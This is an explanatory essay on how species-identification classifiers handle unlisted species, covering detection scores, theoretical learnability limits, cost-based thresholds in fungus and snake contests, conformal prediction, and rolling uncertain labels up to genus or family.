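Hsieh and Li attribute the accepted specimens to overlap, but their closed-set results suggest that this is only part of the reason. When *E. varicolor* was listed, the classifier gave that name to 99.3% of its specimens and to at most about 5% of the others. If the name is treated as a flag, the two rates differ by at least 0.94, so the total variation distance is probably at least that large, though the sample is small. When *E. varicolor* was omitted, the distance check achieved a difference of at most 0.35. For *E. alpina*, the same calculation gives at least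 0.84 when listed and at most 0.21 when omitted. The 20 measurements could therefore separate these species from the others much better than the distance check did.

### Not knowing which differences matter

A classifier trained on two similar species can learn which measurements separate them, but a distance check based on data from only one of them has to treat every measurement as potentially important.

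Suppose two species have 20 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their means differ by 3 on one measurement and are equal on the other 19. A classifier trained on both species can use the measurement that differs to name 93% of specimens correctly. If only one species is listed, the distance check adds up the squared deviations from that species' means on all 20 measurements. This sum averages 20 for the listed species and 29 for the unlisted one. It exceeds 31.4 in 5% of specimens of the listed species and in only about 36% of the unlisted one. The difference between these rates is 0.31, although the overlap limit is 0.87. Using only the measurement that differs would fix this case, but the next unlisted species might differ on another one.

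Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They took the features of four networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the combinations that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But combinations that helped with one unfamiliar set could worsen detection of others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the classifier will receive.

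Sometimes the network has not learned the necessary features. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. A classifier for 2,497 moth species has to learn much finer distinctions, so it should have more features useful for detecting an unlisted moth.

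They argue more broadly that these scores do not measure what they should, which is how likely it is that the input came from a different distribution. A feature score measures whether the features are unusual, and a logit score measures uncertainty about which listed label to choose. For example, an ImageNet photograph that shows several listed objects can produce high uncertainty even though it comes from the training distribution. Logit scores separated such photographs from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

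Li, Lu and colleagues found that common remedies did not solve the problem. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even the largest had an error of over 5% that a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features could not remove. The researchers therefore regard this error as irreducible. That may be too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

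The argument shows that these scores come with no guarantee, but they can still be informative even though they measure the wrong thing. Softmax, for example, did much better than guessing on Open-Insect's local moths.

Balachandran (2026) responds to the argument in *Decodable but Not Detectable* by adding that a faulty test can also cause poor results. A detector of unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos because memos, though treated as new, were a class in the training data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The corrected tests still supported Li, Lu and colleagues. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled examples of the new class had an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. Hsieh and Li avoided the fault by removing the omitted species from every step, including calculating the cutoff.

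### Taxonomic distance in photographs

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measured how detection of unlisted species changes as they become less closely related to the listed ones. They trained networks on iNaturalist photographs of either 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species. They grouped the unlisted species by the number of steps up the taxonomy to the nearest group shared with a listed species. At one step the two species share a genus, at two they share a family, and at seven the unlisted species is a plant or fungus.

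For unlisted species in the same genus as a listed one, the maximum logit score had an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved as the unlisted species became more distantly related, then dropped slightly for plants and fungi, perhaps because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs. A new species that shares many features with a listed one tends to get that species' name with high confidence, which Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap". They did not include softmax in their comparison of scores. Softmax did much better than the maximum logit on Open-Insect's northern moths, so a different score might have caught more of the close relatives.

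They also tried to make networks rely less on features shared by related species. During training, they penalised features that revealed a bird's genus, family or order. For unlisted species that shared a genus with a listed one, AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.9% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects. Detection of more distant organisms got worse, so the method would suit projects where most unlisted species are likely to be close relatives of listed ones.

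Later work found a similar contrast outside biology. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested classifiers that each cover a single kind of image. With one type of error held at 5%, a Mahalanobis score based on a separate "teacher" network had an error rate for the other type of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on held-out classes from the same domain. The paper describes detection within a single domain as largely unsolved.

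### Does a more accurate classifier detect more?

Improving the classifier would be a convenient solution, since developers already know how to do that. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks with higher accuracy on listed classes also tended to detect unlisted classes better. On the standard benchmarks of the time, the correlation between accuracy and detection performance (measured by AUROC) was 0.95. Among networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unlisted categories were similar to the listed ones and 0.63 when they were not.

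Vaze and colleagues used this finding to improve an ordinary classifier. They trained it for longer on more varied images and used the maximum logit score, which raised its AUROC on the TinyImageNet benchmark from 57.7% to 83.0%, slightly above the best specialised methods. Some of the earlier gains reported for specialised methods may therefore have come from better training. Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers have better-calibrated probabilities, which makes low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns inputs from listed classes, so it does not guarantee low confidence on inputs from unlisted classes.

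Later evidence on this correlation is mixed. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that reducing the training data lowered both accuracy and detection. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the correlation seems to hold for classifiers that match images to written labels, but not clearly for object detectors, which also locate objects in an image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found signs that it may not extend to out-of-distribution detection more generally.

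*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison, testing 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different techniques. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38), then declined very slightly above it (−0.08). Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending training images, also compress the features and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Lang and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty on shared features could improve detection while lowering accuracy. Making a weak classifier more accurate therefore seems likely to improve detection, but further accuracy gains in an already good one may not.

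Hsieh and Li's cicada results show that closed-set accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system will reject a particular missing species. Five-species accuracy was 96.57%, but rejection rates ranged from 21.1% to 100% depending on which species was omitted. Hsieh and Li didn't test the correlation directly, because they used the same method throughout.

A high score on the listed species can be a sign that a close relative of one of them is missing from the list. The classifier's errors were concentrated in two pairs of species, one of them *E. alpina* and *E. varicolor*. Removing either of these two from the list makes the remaining species easier to tell apart, but it also leaves an unlisted species that closely resembles a listed one. In the omission test, the shares of listed specimens accepted and named correctly were highest when *E. alpina* or *E. varicolor* was missing, and the check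 rejected those two species least often. Those shares differed by only a few points, so this pattern needs checking in a larger collection.

### When detection is learnable

Theorists have asked whether more data could solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on listed classes, can get as close as desired to the performance of the best available detector, given enough data. The algorithm must do this for every combination of listed and unlisted inputs under consideration, without knowing how common unlisted inputs will be.

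They proved that this is generally impossible when listed and unlisted inputs overlap. Suppose a listed cicada species and an unlisted one can have the same measurements. The system should reject a specimen with those measurements where the unlisted species is common, but accept it where that species is rare. The training specimens are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both places, however many specimens of the listed species it is trained on.

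Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain unlearnable even when listed and unlisted inputs never overlap. A finite set of specimens does not show where the listed species' range ends, and an unlisted species could begin just beyond the last specimen.

They also give conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that every unlisted input is more than a fixed distance τ from every possible listed input. The algorithm can then accept anything within τ of a training specimen and reject the rest. It never accepts an unlisted input, and wrongly rejects fewer listed ones as specimens accumulate. If the listed inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one can calculate in advance how many specimens are enough.

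This is almost the same procedure as "best close match" in DNA barcoding, with τ as the cutoff, and it depends on a gap like the barcode gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection methods may work in practice because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties of this kind. Such a gap is more likely to separate a European list from Australian moths than from the local relatives of listed species. The algorithm also needs a value for τ, and choosing one for an incomplete library requires knowing how closely an unmeasured species could resemble a listed one.

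## Choosing the threshold

The best threshold for a rejection score depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common unlisted species are where people use the classifier.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct name costs nothing and a wrong name costs more than a withheld one. If a name has a 90% chance of being right, giving it costs, on average, a tenth of the cost of an error. The program should give the name if this average is no higher than the cost of abstaining. Rearranging gives

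chance of being right ≥ 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error)

This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a museum needs one minute to identify a photograph that the program left unnamed, and 20 minutes to find and correct a wrong record. An error then takes 20 times as long to deal with as an abstention, so the program should give a name only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. If finding and correcting a wrong record took two minutes, 50% would be enough.

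The rule applies to the full chance that the name is right, which is the softmax score multiplied by the chance that the species is listed. The three-species classifier called a Jersey tiger a scarlet tiger with a softmax score of 97.6%, which is above the 95% threshold. If there is a 10% chance that the moth is unlisted, the chance that the name is right is 0.976 × 0.9, or 87.8%, and the program should abstain. Even a 3% chance of an unlisted species would put the result just below 95%.

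### How common unlisted species are

The chance that a particular moth is unlisted depends on its photograph and on how common unlisted species are at the site. This example uses 10,000 images and the detector from the first section, which flags 60% of unlisted images and 5% of listed ones.

| Share of images that are unlisted | Unlisted images flagged | Listed images flagged | Flags that are correct | Unlisted images accepted | Accepted images that are unlisted |
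|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% | 400 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 1,800 | 350 | 84% | 1,200 | 15% |

When 1% of images show unlisted species, a specialist who checks the flagged images will find about eight images of listed species for every one of an unlisted species, but almost all the accepted images show listed species. When 30% of images show unlisted species, most flags are correct, but about one accepted image in seven gets a wrong name because its species is unlisted.

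If the detector accepts the Jersey tiger, and there is no other evidence about whether the species is listed, the chance that "scarlet tiger" is right is about 97% at the first site and 83% at the third. If an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention, the program should give the name at the first site and withhold it at the third, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same.

A share of 30% is realistic. FungiCLEF, an annual contest in identifying fungi, uses photographs that the public sends to the Atlas of Danish Fungi. Picek, Šulc and colleagues report in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* that about 30% of the observations in both the validation and public test sets showed species absent from the training data. These species made up 1,629 of the 2,713 species in the validation set.

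The share of unlisted species also affects where the threshold should be. The average cost is lowest if the system flags an image when

density among unlisted images / density among listed images > (cost of a false flag / cost of a missed unlisted image) × (share listed / share unlisted)

Suppose that missing an unlisted species and wrongly flagging a listed one are equally bad. At a site where 1% of images show unlisted species, an image is worth flagging only if it is at least 99 times as typical of unlisted species as of listed ones. At a site where 30% do, the threshold falls to about 2.3 times.

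A user who does not know the local share can estimate it from the number of flags:

share unlisted = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With 2,150 flags in 10,000 images, the estimate is (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 30%. It is accurate only if both rates are. Suppose the true share was 30%, but the local unlisted species were close relatives of listed ones and the detector caught only 35% of them, as happened with the cicada *Euterpnosia varicolor*. There would then be 1,400 flags, and the estimate would be 16%. The DNA method PROTAX has a similar weakness, since the user must supply the number of missing species.

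### Separate thresholds for 20 fish species

Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to fit thresholds to a purpose in *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*. They trained a neural network on 69,169 images of 20 reef fish species, taken from 130 underwater videos near Mayotte. They then used 6,320 images from another 20 videos to set a threshold for each species. If the softmax score was below the threshold for the species the network had chosen, the system returned "unsure". They tested the system on 13,232 images from a further 25 videos. The three sets came from different days and sites, so the network couldn't do well just by recognising a particular reef.

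Without thresholds, the network named 78% of the test images correctly, averaged over species. Villon and colleagues then tried thresholds with three aims. The table shows a best case, in which they used the test images both to set the thresholds and to measure the results.

| Aim | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 78.0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Keep every correct name possible | 78.0% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
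| At most 5% wrong for each species, where possible | 75.5% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| As few wrong names as possible | 68.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

With thresholds set on the separate 6,320 images, the strictest aim gave 2.98% wrong names. The first aim halved the errors without losing correct names, because some wrong names had lower scores than any correct one. Moving from the first aim to the strictest meant leaving almost a third of the images for a person to identify.

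Villon and colleagues recommend the first aim for spotting invasive species such as lionfish, because an expert can discard a few false alarms but cannot recover a sighting the classifier missed. They recommend the strictest aim for measuring the abundance of every species in a small dataset when many experts can help.

On average, the method missed the 5% target for the second aim, even with thresholds set on the test images. For some species, no threshold could reach it. The way the method sets thresholds may also have contributed. It sets the threshold for species A using all the images of A, including those the network called B, but it applies B's threshold to any fish the network calls B.

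All the test fish belonged to the 20 listed species. The 2.98% therefore measures how often the system confused listed species with one another, and the error rate on a reef with unlisted fish could be much higher.

### Thresholds for a plankton community

Ecologists who monitor plankton usually care more about how abundant each group is than about individual images. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind Open-Insect) studied how thresholds affect abundance estimates. They used three image collections: animal plankton from the Baltic Sea, plant-like plankton from the Baltic Sea, and plankton from Lake Greifensee in Switzerland. They left some categories in each collection out of training, including both organisms and debris such as bubbles and fibres.

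The classifiers named 96% to 98% of listed images correctly but gave 28% to 50% of unlisted images a softmax score of at least 0.90. The errors followed a pattern, with most bivalves in the Baltic animal plankton labeled as gastropods, so a sample full of bivalves would seem to show a sharp rise in gastropods.

Chen, Huang and colleagues measured the damage with a score they call open-set community distortion. It compares the true and estimated shares of each listed group, with one more category for everything unlisted:

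distortion = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares)

Suppose a sample contains 60% copepods, 30% water fleas and 10% unlisted organisms, and the system reports 50%, 25% and 25%. The differences are 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, so the distortion is 15%.

Mistakes can cancel out in totals like these. If 11% of images were unlisted, the detector that flags 60% of unlisted and 5% of listed images would report the correct share of unlisted images, because it would wrongly flag as many listed images as it missed unlisted ones. A good threshold for counting can therefore be a poor one for finding new species.

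The researchers assembled artificial communities of 500 images, with different mixes of groups and different shares of unlisted images. They compared four ways of setting a threshold on the softmax score:

| Threshold chosen to | Baltic animal plankton | Baltic plant-like plankton | Swiss lake plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 95% of unlisted images | 69.5% | 42.4% | 52.2% |
| Get the best F1 score for detecting unlisted images | 49.8% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
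| Accept 95% of listed images | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Minimise distortion in validation communities | 11.8% | 14.2% | 12.0% |

Requiring the system to catch 95% of unlisted images caused the most distortion, because it also rejected many listed organisms and made common groups look rare. For the Swiss lake, distortion was 52.2%, compared with 19.9% with no threshold. Setting the threshold on validation communities worked best in the two Baltic collections, but only slightly better than setting it to accept 95% of listed images.

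A single threshold also had to work for communities with very different shares of unlisted images. In one set of Baltic communities where 40% of images were unlisted, the threshold chosen on the validation communities gave a distortion of 11.0%. The best threshold for those communities would have given 5.3%, but finding it required the correct labels of the test images.

The method depends on validation communities that resemble the real ones. When Chen, Huang and colleagues sampled the Baltic animal plankton at its natural frequencies, 10% of the validation images were unlisted but 71% of the test images were, and the threshold did not work well on the test images. The method also did worse than simpler rules in communities where 20% or 40% of the images were debris, because the validation communities with unlisted images contained no debris.

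The threshold can also depend on which ecological measure it is meant to preserve. For the Baltic animal plankton, the researchers chose another threshold that best preserved two common diversity indices, Shannon's and Simpson's, in the validation communities. In the test communities, this threshold raised the distortion to 21.2%. It preserved Simpson's index slightly better than the threshold chosen to minimise distortion, but Shannon's slightly worse.

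### Poisonous fungi and venomous snakes

In 2023 and 2024, FungiCLEF gave 100 penalty points for classifying a poisonous fungus as edible and 1 for the reverse. To minimise this penalty, a program with accurate probabilities should treat a fungus as edible only if the chance that it is poisonous is below 1/101, or about 1%. Another score added 1 penalty point for every wrong species name, including any name given to an unlisted species instead of "unknown".

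The 2023 contest had another score, meant for biologists looking for new species. It gave 10 penalty points for missing an unlisted species, 1 for confusing two listed species, and 0.1 for calling a listed species "unknown". The best team averaged 1.9 points per observation, but a program that always answered "unknown" would have averaged at most 0.1, because it would have made mistakes only on listed species. Picek, Šulc and colleagues note that none of the teams that described their methods had optimised its decisions for each scoring rule. The penalties were also a problem, since they allowed a program to get an excellent score without identifying anything.

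In 2024 the species-and-poison score decided the contest, and the winning team designed its system around the cost of poisoning. Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, describe three main changes:

- They trained the network to predict the genus as well as the species, which lowered the average poison cost from 0.220 to 0.181 on the validation data. Most genera contain only edible species, so recognising the genus helps to separate edible fungi from poisonous ones.
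- They gave a poisonous species priority if its probability was more than a tenth of the highest probability. If an edible species had 40% and a poisonous one 5%, the system would name the poisonous one. This lowered the poison cost from 0.181 to 0.076, while the share of wrong species answers rose only from 41.0% to 41.6%.
- They used two thresholds for answering "unknown". The system needed much more uncertainty to reject a poisonous name than an edible one.

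With only two candidate species and accurate probabilities, treating the mistake of calling a poisonous species edible as 100 times worse than the reverse would justify naming the poisonous one even if it were only a hundredth as likely as the other. On the validation data, however, a threshold of a twentieth did slightly worse than a tenth, which suggests that the network's low probabilities overstated the real chances. Wolf and colleagues had trained it with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over all species and could have this effect.

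The two "unknown" thresholds were entropy values, with final values of 2.5 for edible species and 7 for poisonous ones. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more species. If the team used natural logarithms, as is usual, the thresholds match probability spread evenly over about 12 and about 1,100 species. The list had 1,604 species, so the system would almost never replace the name of a poisonous species with "unknown".

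This makes sense under the contest's rules, which counted "unknown" as edible, so abstaining on a poisonous fungus carried the same 100-point penalty as calling it edible. For someone picking mushrooms, "unknown" should mean "do not eat", which would make it one of the safest answers.

The prices changed the ranking. These are the top three teams' results on the hidden test data, as Wolf and colleagues report them:

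| Team | Wrong species answers | Average poison cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IES (Wolf and colleagues) | 31.1% | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| jack-etheredge | 24.4% | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 39.0% | 0.072 | 0.462 |

The runner-up identified more species correctly but lost narrowly because it had a higher penalty for errors involving poisonous species. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas) gives the winner a combined score of 0.362 instead of 0.401, but the top three teams are the same. *FungiTastic* (2024), a later collection of fungus photographs, keeps unequal penalties for errors involving poisonous species and for missed new species.

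SnakeCLEF, a similar contest for snakes, used smaller differences in price. Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, set these costs:

| Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Venomous snake called harmless | 5 |
| Venomous snake called another venomous species | 2 |
| Harmless snake called venomous | 2 |
| Harmless snake called another harmless species | 1 |

If the only candidates are one venomous and one harmless species, the program should name the venomous one when its probability is above 2/7, or about 29%. The organisers stress that the penalties behind this threshold are illustrative. They assumed a single antivenom that works for every venomous bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person, whereas real antivenoms work only against certain species and can cause fatal reactions. The penalties also don't cover withholding a name.

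The 2023 winner received a total of 908 penalty points for 3,765 snakes, although another team had a higher average F1 score. The top three teams had similar totals in Central America, from 239 to 260, but in India the winner received 648 points and the next two teams received 1,170 and 1,363.

The penalties for errors also influenced how some teams trained their models. *Do Not Lose to Losses for SnakeCLEF2024* (2024) tested several loss functions that took venom into account, while keeping the organisers' baseline network and training settings. "Soft targets", which spread the correct answer over several species according to how venomous they are, gave the best results on the contest's metrics. But scores were worse overall that year. According to Picek, Hrúz and Durso, in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024*, the best penalty score for India rose from 648 to 1,844, probably because new limits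 on computing power ruled out the previous year's systems.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

All these thresholds come from past results and carry no guarantee about future errors. Conformal prediction does offer one, whatever the underlying classifier. Instead of a single name, it gives a set of names that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. One common version works as follows:

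1. Take 99 labelled photographs that the classifier was not trained on.
2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct species. A high value means that the correct species looked improbable.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new photograph, list every species for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.80, which means every species with a probability of at least 20%.

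The guarantee requires the 99 photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new photograph's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct species. Photographs drawn at random from one population are exchangeable, but a new photograph taken in a different forest or with a new camera may not be exchangeable with the other 99.

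The 90% is an average over all photographs, so the sets could contain the correct name for 95% of common moths but only 50% of rare ones and still meet the guarantee.

An unlisted species breaks the guarantee because its name can never be in the set. The Jersey tiger gets a set with one name, scarlet tiger, which looks like a confident answer. If 30% of a site's moths belong to unlisted species and the sets contain the correct name for 90% of the others, they contain it for only 63% of all moths. Lowering the 20% cutoff adds listed names to the sets but cannot raise that figure above 70%.

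The guarantee can fail in this way even if every photograph is a random draw from the same site, since a new photograph may show a species that none of the earlier ones did. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of the shortfall. If the target is 90% and the chance of a new species is 30%, the sets contain the correct name between 60% and 70% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they contain it at least 89% of the time, so the problem matters mainly when new species are common compared with the permitted error.

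### Adding a label for new species

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding a label, the "joker", for all unseen species. The system leaves the joker out of a set only if there is enough evidence that the photograph does not show such a species.

The share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new species. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea, and Good published it in 1953. If 199 of 1,999 photographs each show a species that appears in no other photograph, the estimate is about 10%. Xie and colleagues turn this into a statistical test by adding 1 to both numbers, which gives 200/2,000, or exactly 10%.

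The test can also use the photograph itself. The system measures how closely the new moth resembles the species seen at least twice, then counts how many of the 199 one-off moths resemble those species at least as closely. If 39 do, the value is (39 + 1)/2,000, or 2%. If the developer allows a 3% error for this test, the system can leave the joker out. A moth that looks less like the familiar species would get a higher value, and the system would keep the joker if that value were above 3%.

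This error allowance is part of the total. If the total is 10%, a developer might allow 3% for wrongly leaving out the joker, 6% for leaving out the correct listed species, and 1% for wrongly deciding that a species must be new. Xie and colleagues proved that the sets then contain the correct label, or the joker if the species is new, at least 90% of the time. In practice they choose the split by testing different ones on the data. This can invalidate the proof, but the sets still reached their target in the experiments.

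They tested the method on simulated data and on photographs of celebrities, where a person absent from the labelled data stands in for a new species. The method reached its 80% target at every size tested, from 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short when there were few labelled photographs. They did not test the method on photographs of other organisms.

The method could fail badly on the data normally used to train species classifiers. iNaturalist, for example, normally adds a species to its model only if it has at least 100 photographs of it. This filter removes every species that appears only once, so the test would treat new species as almost impossible and always leave out the joker. A developer would have to keep the records of rare species for this calculation, and the records would have to be a fair sample of what users will photograph.

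### Controlling the error rate among the answers

Developers can use conformal risk control to limit errors among the names a system gives. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the developer tries a series of thresholds on labelled examples and counts the errors among those the system answers. A statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, converts each count into a cautious upper estimate of the true error rate. The developer then picks the threshold at which the system answers the most examples while this estimate stays within the permitted limit.

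Even if the system makes no errors, the bound requires 29 answered examples to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%. Many species on a long list will have too few labelled photographs for a threshold of their own.

The guarantee also applies only to the mix of examples used to set the threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on listed moths to limit errors to 5%, then installs the system at the site where 30% of moths are unlisted. If the detector accepts 40% of the unlisted moths and 95% of the listed ones, about 15% of the names the system gives are wrong because the species is unlisted. The permitted errors on listed moths could bring the total to about 20%.

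Salem and colleagues tested a milder kind of change, in which familiar groups become more or less common. When language models answered multiple-choice questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Their method instead sets separate thresholds for nested groups, such as all questions, one subject, and the hard questions in that subject. It uses a stricter bound so that the limits hold for all groups at once. If the narrowest group's threshold doesn't allow an answer, the system tries the threshold for the next wider group.

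On one set of science questions, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder set, the same two models either abstained on every question or still slightly exceeded the limit in the worst group.

A developer could use genera and families as the nested groups for a species classifier, which would help if the mix of listed moths changed from one site to another. But the method needs labelled examples from every group it covers, and an unlisted species has none. An unlisted moth would get a threshold set on its listed relatives, and the guarantee would not apply to it.

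## Naming a higher rank instead of refusing

A photograph too poor to identify the species may still be good enough to identify the genus or family. Roll-up replaces an uncertain species label with the name of a higher-ranked group if the probabilities of the species in that group add up to a high enough total. It uses only the classifier's probabilities and a table of which species belong to which groups, so the classifier does not need retraining.

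Suppose a camera trap photographs an animal at dusk, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Species | Genus | Family | Order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | *Cervus* | Cervidae | Artiodactyla | 40% |
| Sika deer | *Cervus* | Cervidae | Artiodactyla | 30% |
| Wild boar | *Sus* | Suidae | Artiodactyla | 20% |
| Brown hare | *Lepus* | Leporidae | Lagomorpha | 10% |

With a threshold of 65%, no species qualifies. The program starts from the most probable species, the red deer, and moves up one rank at a time, adding the probabilities of all the listed species in each group. The genus *Cervus* gets 40% + 30% = 70%, so the program answers *Cervus*. With a threshold of 75%, the genus would fall short, and so would the deer family, which contains no other listed species. The program would then answer with the order Artiodactyla, which also includes the boar and gets 90%.

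For a sika deer, the genus *Cervus* is a correct answer even if the classifier's best guess at the species was wrong. Naming a higher rank works well when a classifier mostly confuses close relatives, because those species share a genus or family.

### Wildlife Insights, SpeciesNet and iNaturalist

Wildlife Insights is an online platform where conservation projects store and identify camera-trap images. Its software used to return "No CV Result" (CV stands for computer vision) when no species reached 65% confidence, or when "blank" was the best label but scored below 95%. In December 2020, Wildlife Insights (2020) introduced roll-up, which names a higher rank, up to class, using the same 65% threshold. It reported up to 40% fewer empty results, but that figure does not measure whether the added answers were correct. From 2022, according to Wildlife Insights' *New AI model released* (2022),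 "No CV Result" meant that the model was not confident at any rank.

The platform now uses SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million images and released for anyone to download in 2025. The documentation for Google's *SpeciesNet* describes a sequence of decisions whose main aim is to reduce the time people spend reviewing images:

1. A detector called MegaDetector looks for animals, people and vehicles.
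2. A classifier scores the image against more than 2,000 labels, including species, higher groups such as the cat family, and "blank".
3. If the detector is highly confident that it has found a person or vehicle, that is the answer.
4. If the classifier is confident that the image is blank and the detector finds little sign of an animal, the answer is "blank". Above 99%, "blank" wins whatever the detector has found.
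5. If the user has given a country, a geographic filter checks whether the most probable species may occur there.
6. If there is still no answer, the program rolls the label up to a genus, family, order, class or kingdom with a good enough score.
7. If that fails but the detector is reasonably confident, the answer is "animal".
8. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

Apart from the 99%, the documentation describes the cutoffs only in words such as "high" and "good". A trial by Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, suggests that the 65% rule is still in use. They ran the program on 13 camera-trap images from Queensland, taken from records of feral pigs and cats. SpeciesNet gave a species name for eight, a higher rank for four and no result for one. These are the four that it rolled up and the least certain of the eight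 species names:

| Most probable species | Score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wild boar | 65.6% | Wild boar |
| Wild boar | 62.2% | Pig family (Suidae) |
| Domestic dog | 43.8% | Mammal |
| Wild boar | 40.4% | Artiodactyla |
| Large-antlered muntjac | 20.6% | Artiodactyla |

The muntjac is a deer from Southeast Asia and is unlikely to be found in Queensland. Most of the images showed pigs, and for those the taxonomic order was still right.

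SpeciesNet also records which step produced each answer, for example "classifier+rollup_to_family". This is less informative than the signs taxonomists use to record why they stopped, because the same entry could result from a blurred photograph, a pair of similar species or a species missing from the list.

iNaturalist uses roll-up in two places. When it suggests names, it adds scores up the tree to find a common ancestor with a higher combined score, as a staff member explained in the comments on iNaturalist's first model update after March 2020. It also applies the idea before training. iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, a post from June 2019, describes pooling the photographs of species with too few of their own into a genus or family label until there are enough to train on. The model can then learn what such a genus looks like directly, without relying on the scores of its better-photographed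 species.

The 2019 post compares the resulting model with its predecessor, counting a suggestion as right if it was the correct taxon or one of its ancestors. In California and Europe, the two models got almost the same number right, but the new one was less specific in California and more specific in Europe. In South Africa, the new model got many more right, with nearly twice as many correct species names. The new model was also trained on more recent photographs, so pooling may explain only part of the gain.

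iNaturalist also used higher ranks to make up for a weaker model. To fit the classifier on a phone for its Seek app, it had to compress the file, which made the model slightly less accurate. The phone version therefore gives a higher rank more often, which keeps its error rate similar to that of the larger version on the web.

### Measured gains

*Introducing TropiCam-AI* (Zampetti, Santini and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. TropiCam-AI identifies monkeys, sloths, birds and other animals in photos from cameras in the canopy of tropical American forests. It has 84 labels, most of them species. If the best label scores below 75%, the program adds up the probabilities by genus, then family, order and class, and names the first group that reaches 75%. If none does, it returns "unknown animal".

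In one image, only part of a black spider monkey was visible. The species scored 64.3% and the genus also scored below 75%, but the family, Atelidae, scored 83.1%, so the classifier returned the family.

Roll-up raised accuracy on the test images from 90.7% to 95.0%, removing almost half of the errors. Zampetti and colleagues chose the 75% threshold using the same test images, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. The 95.0% also counts a correct family or order as a success. For example, accuracy on the titi monkey *Cheracebus torquatus* rose from zero to 58.6%, mostly because the program identified the animal as a primate. For all but three of the species, most answers were still species names.

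A harder test used 1,880 images from a separate survey in the Brazilian Amazon, which took place in an area covered by the training data but followed a different protocol. Zampetti and colleagues combined the images from each animal's visit and measured recall, the share of visits that got a correct name at some rank. Recall was 83.7% with the 75% threshold and 93.3% with a 95% threshold, which gives more answers at higher ranks. At 75%, the program mistook some woolly monkeys for spider monkeys and some bald uakaris for capuchins, all from a few images that showed the animals only partly.

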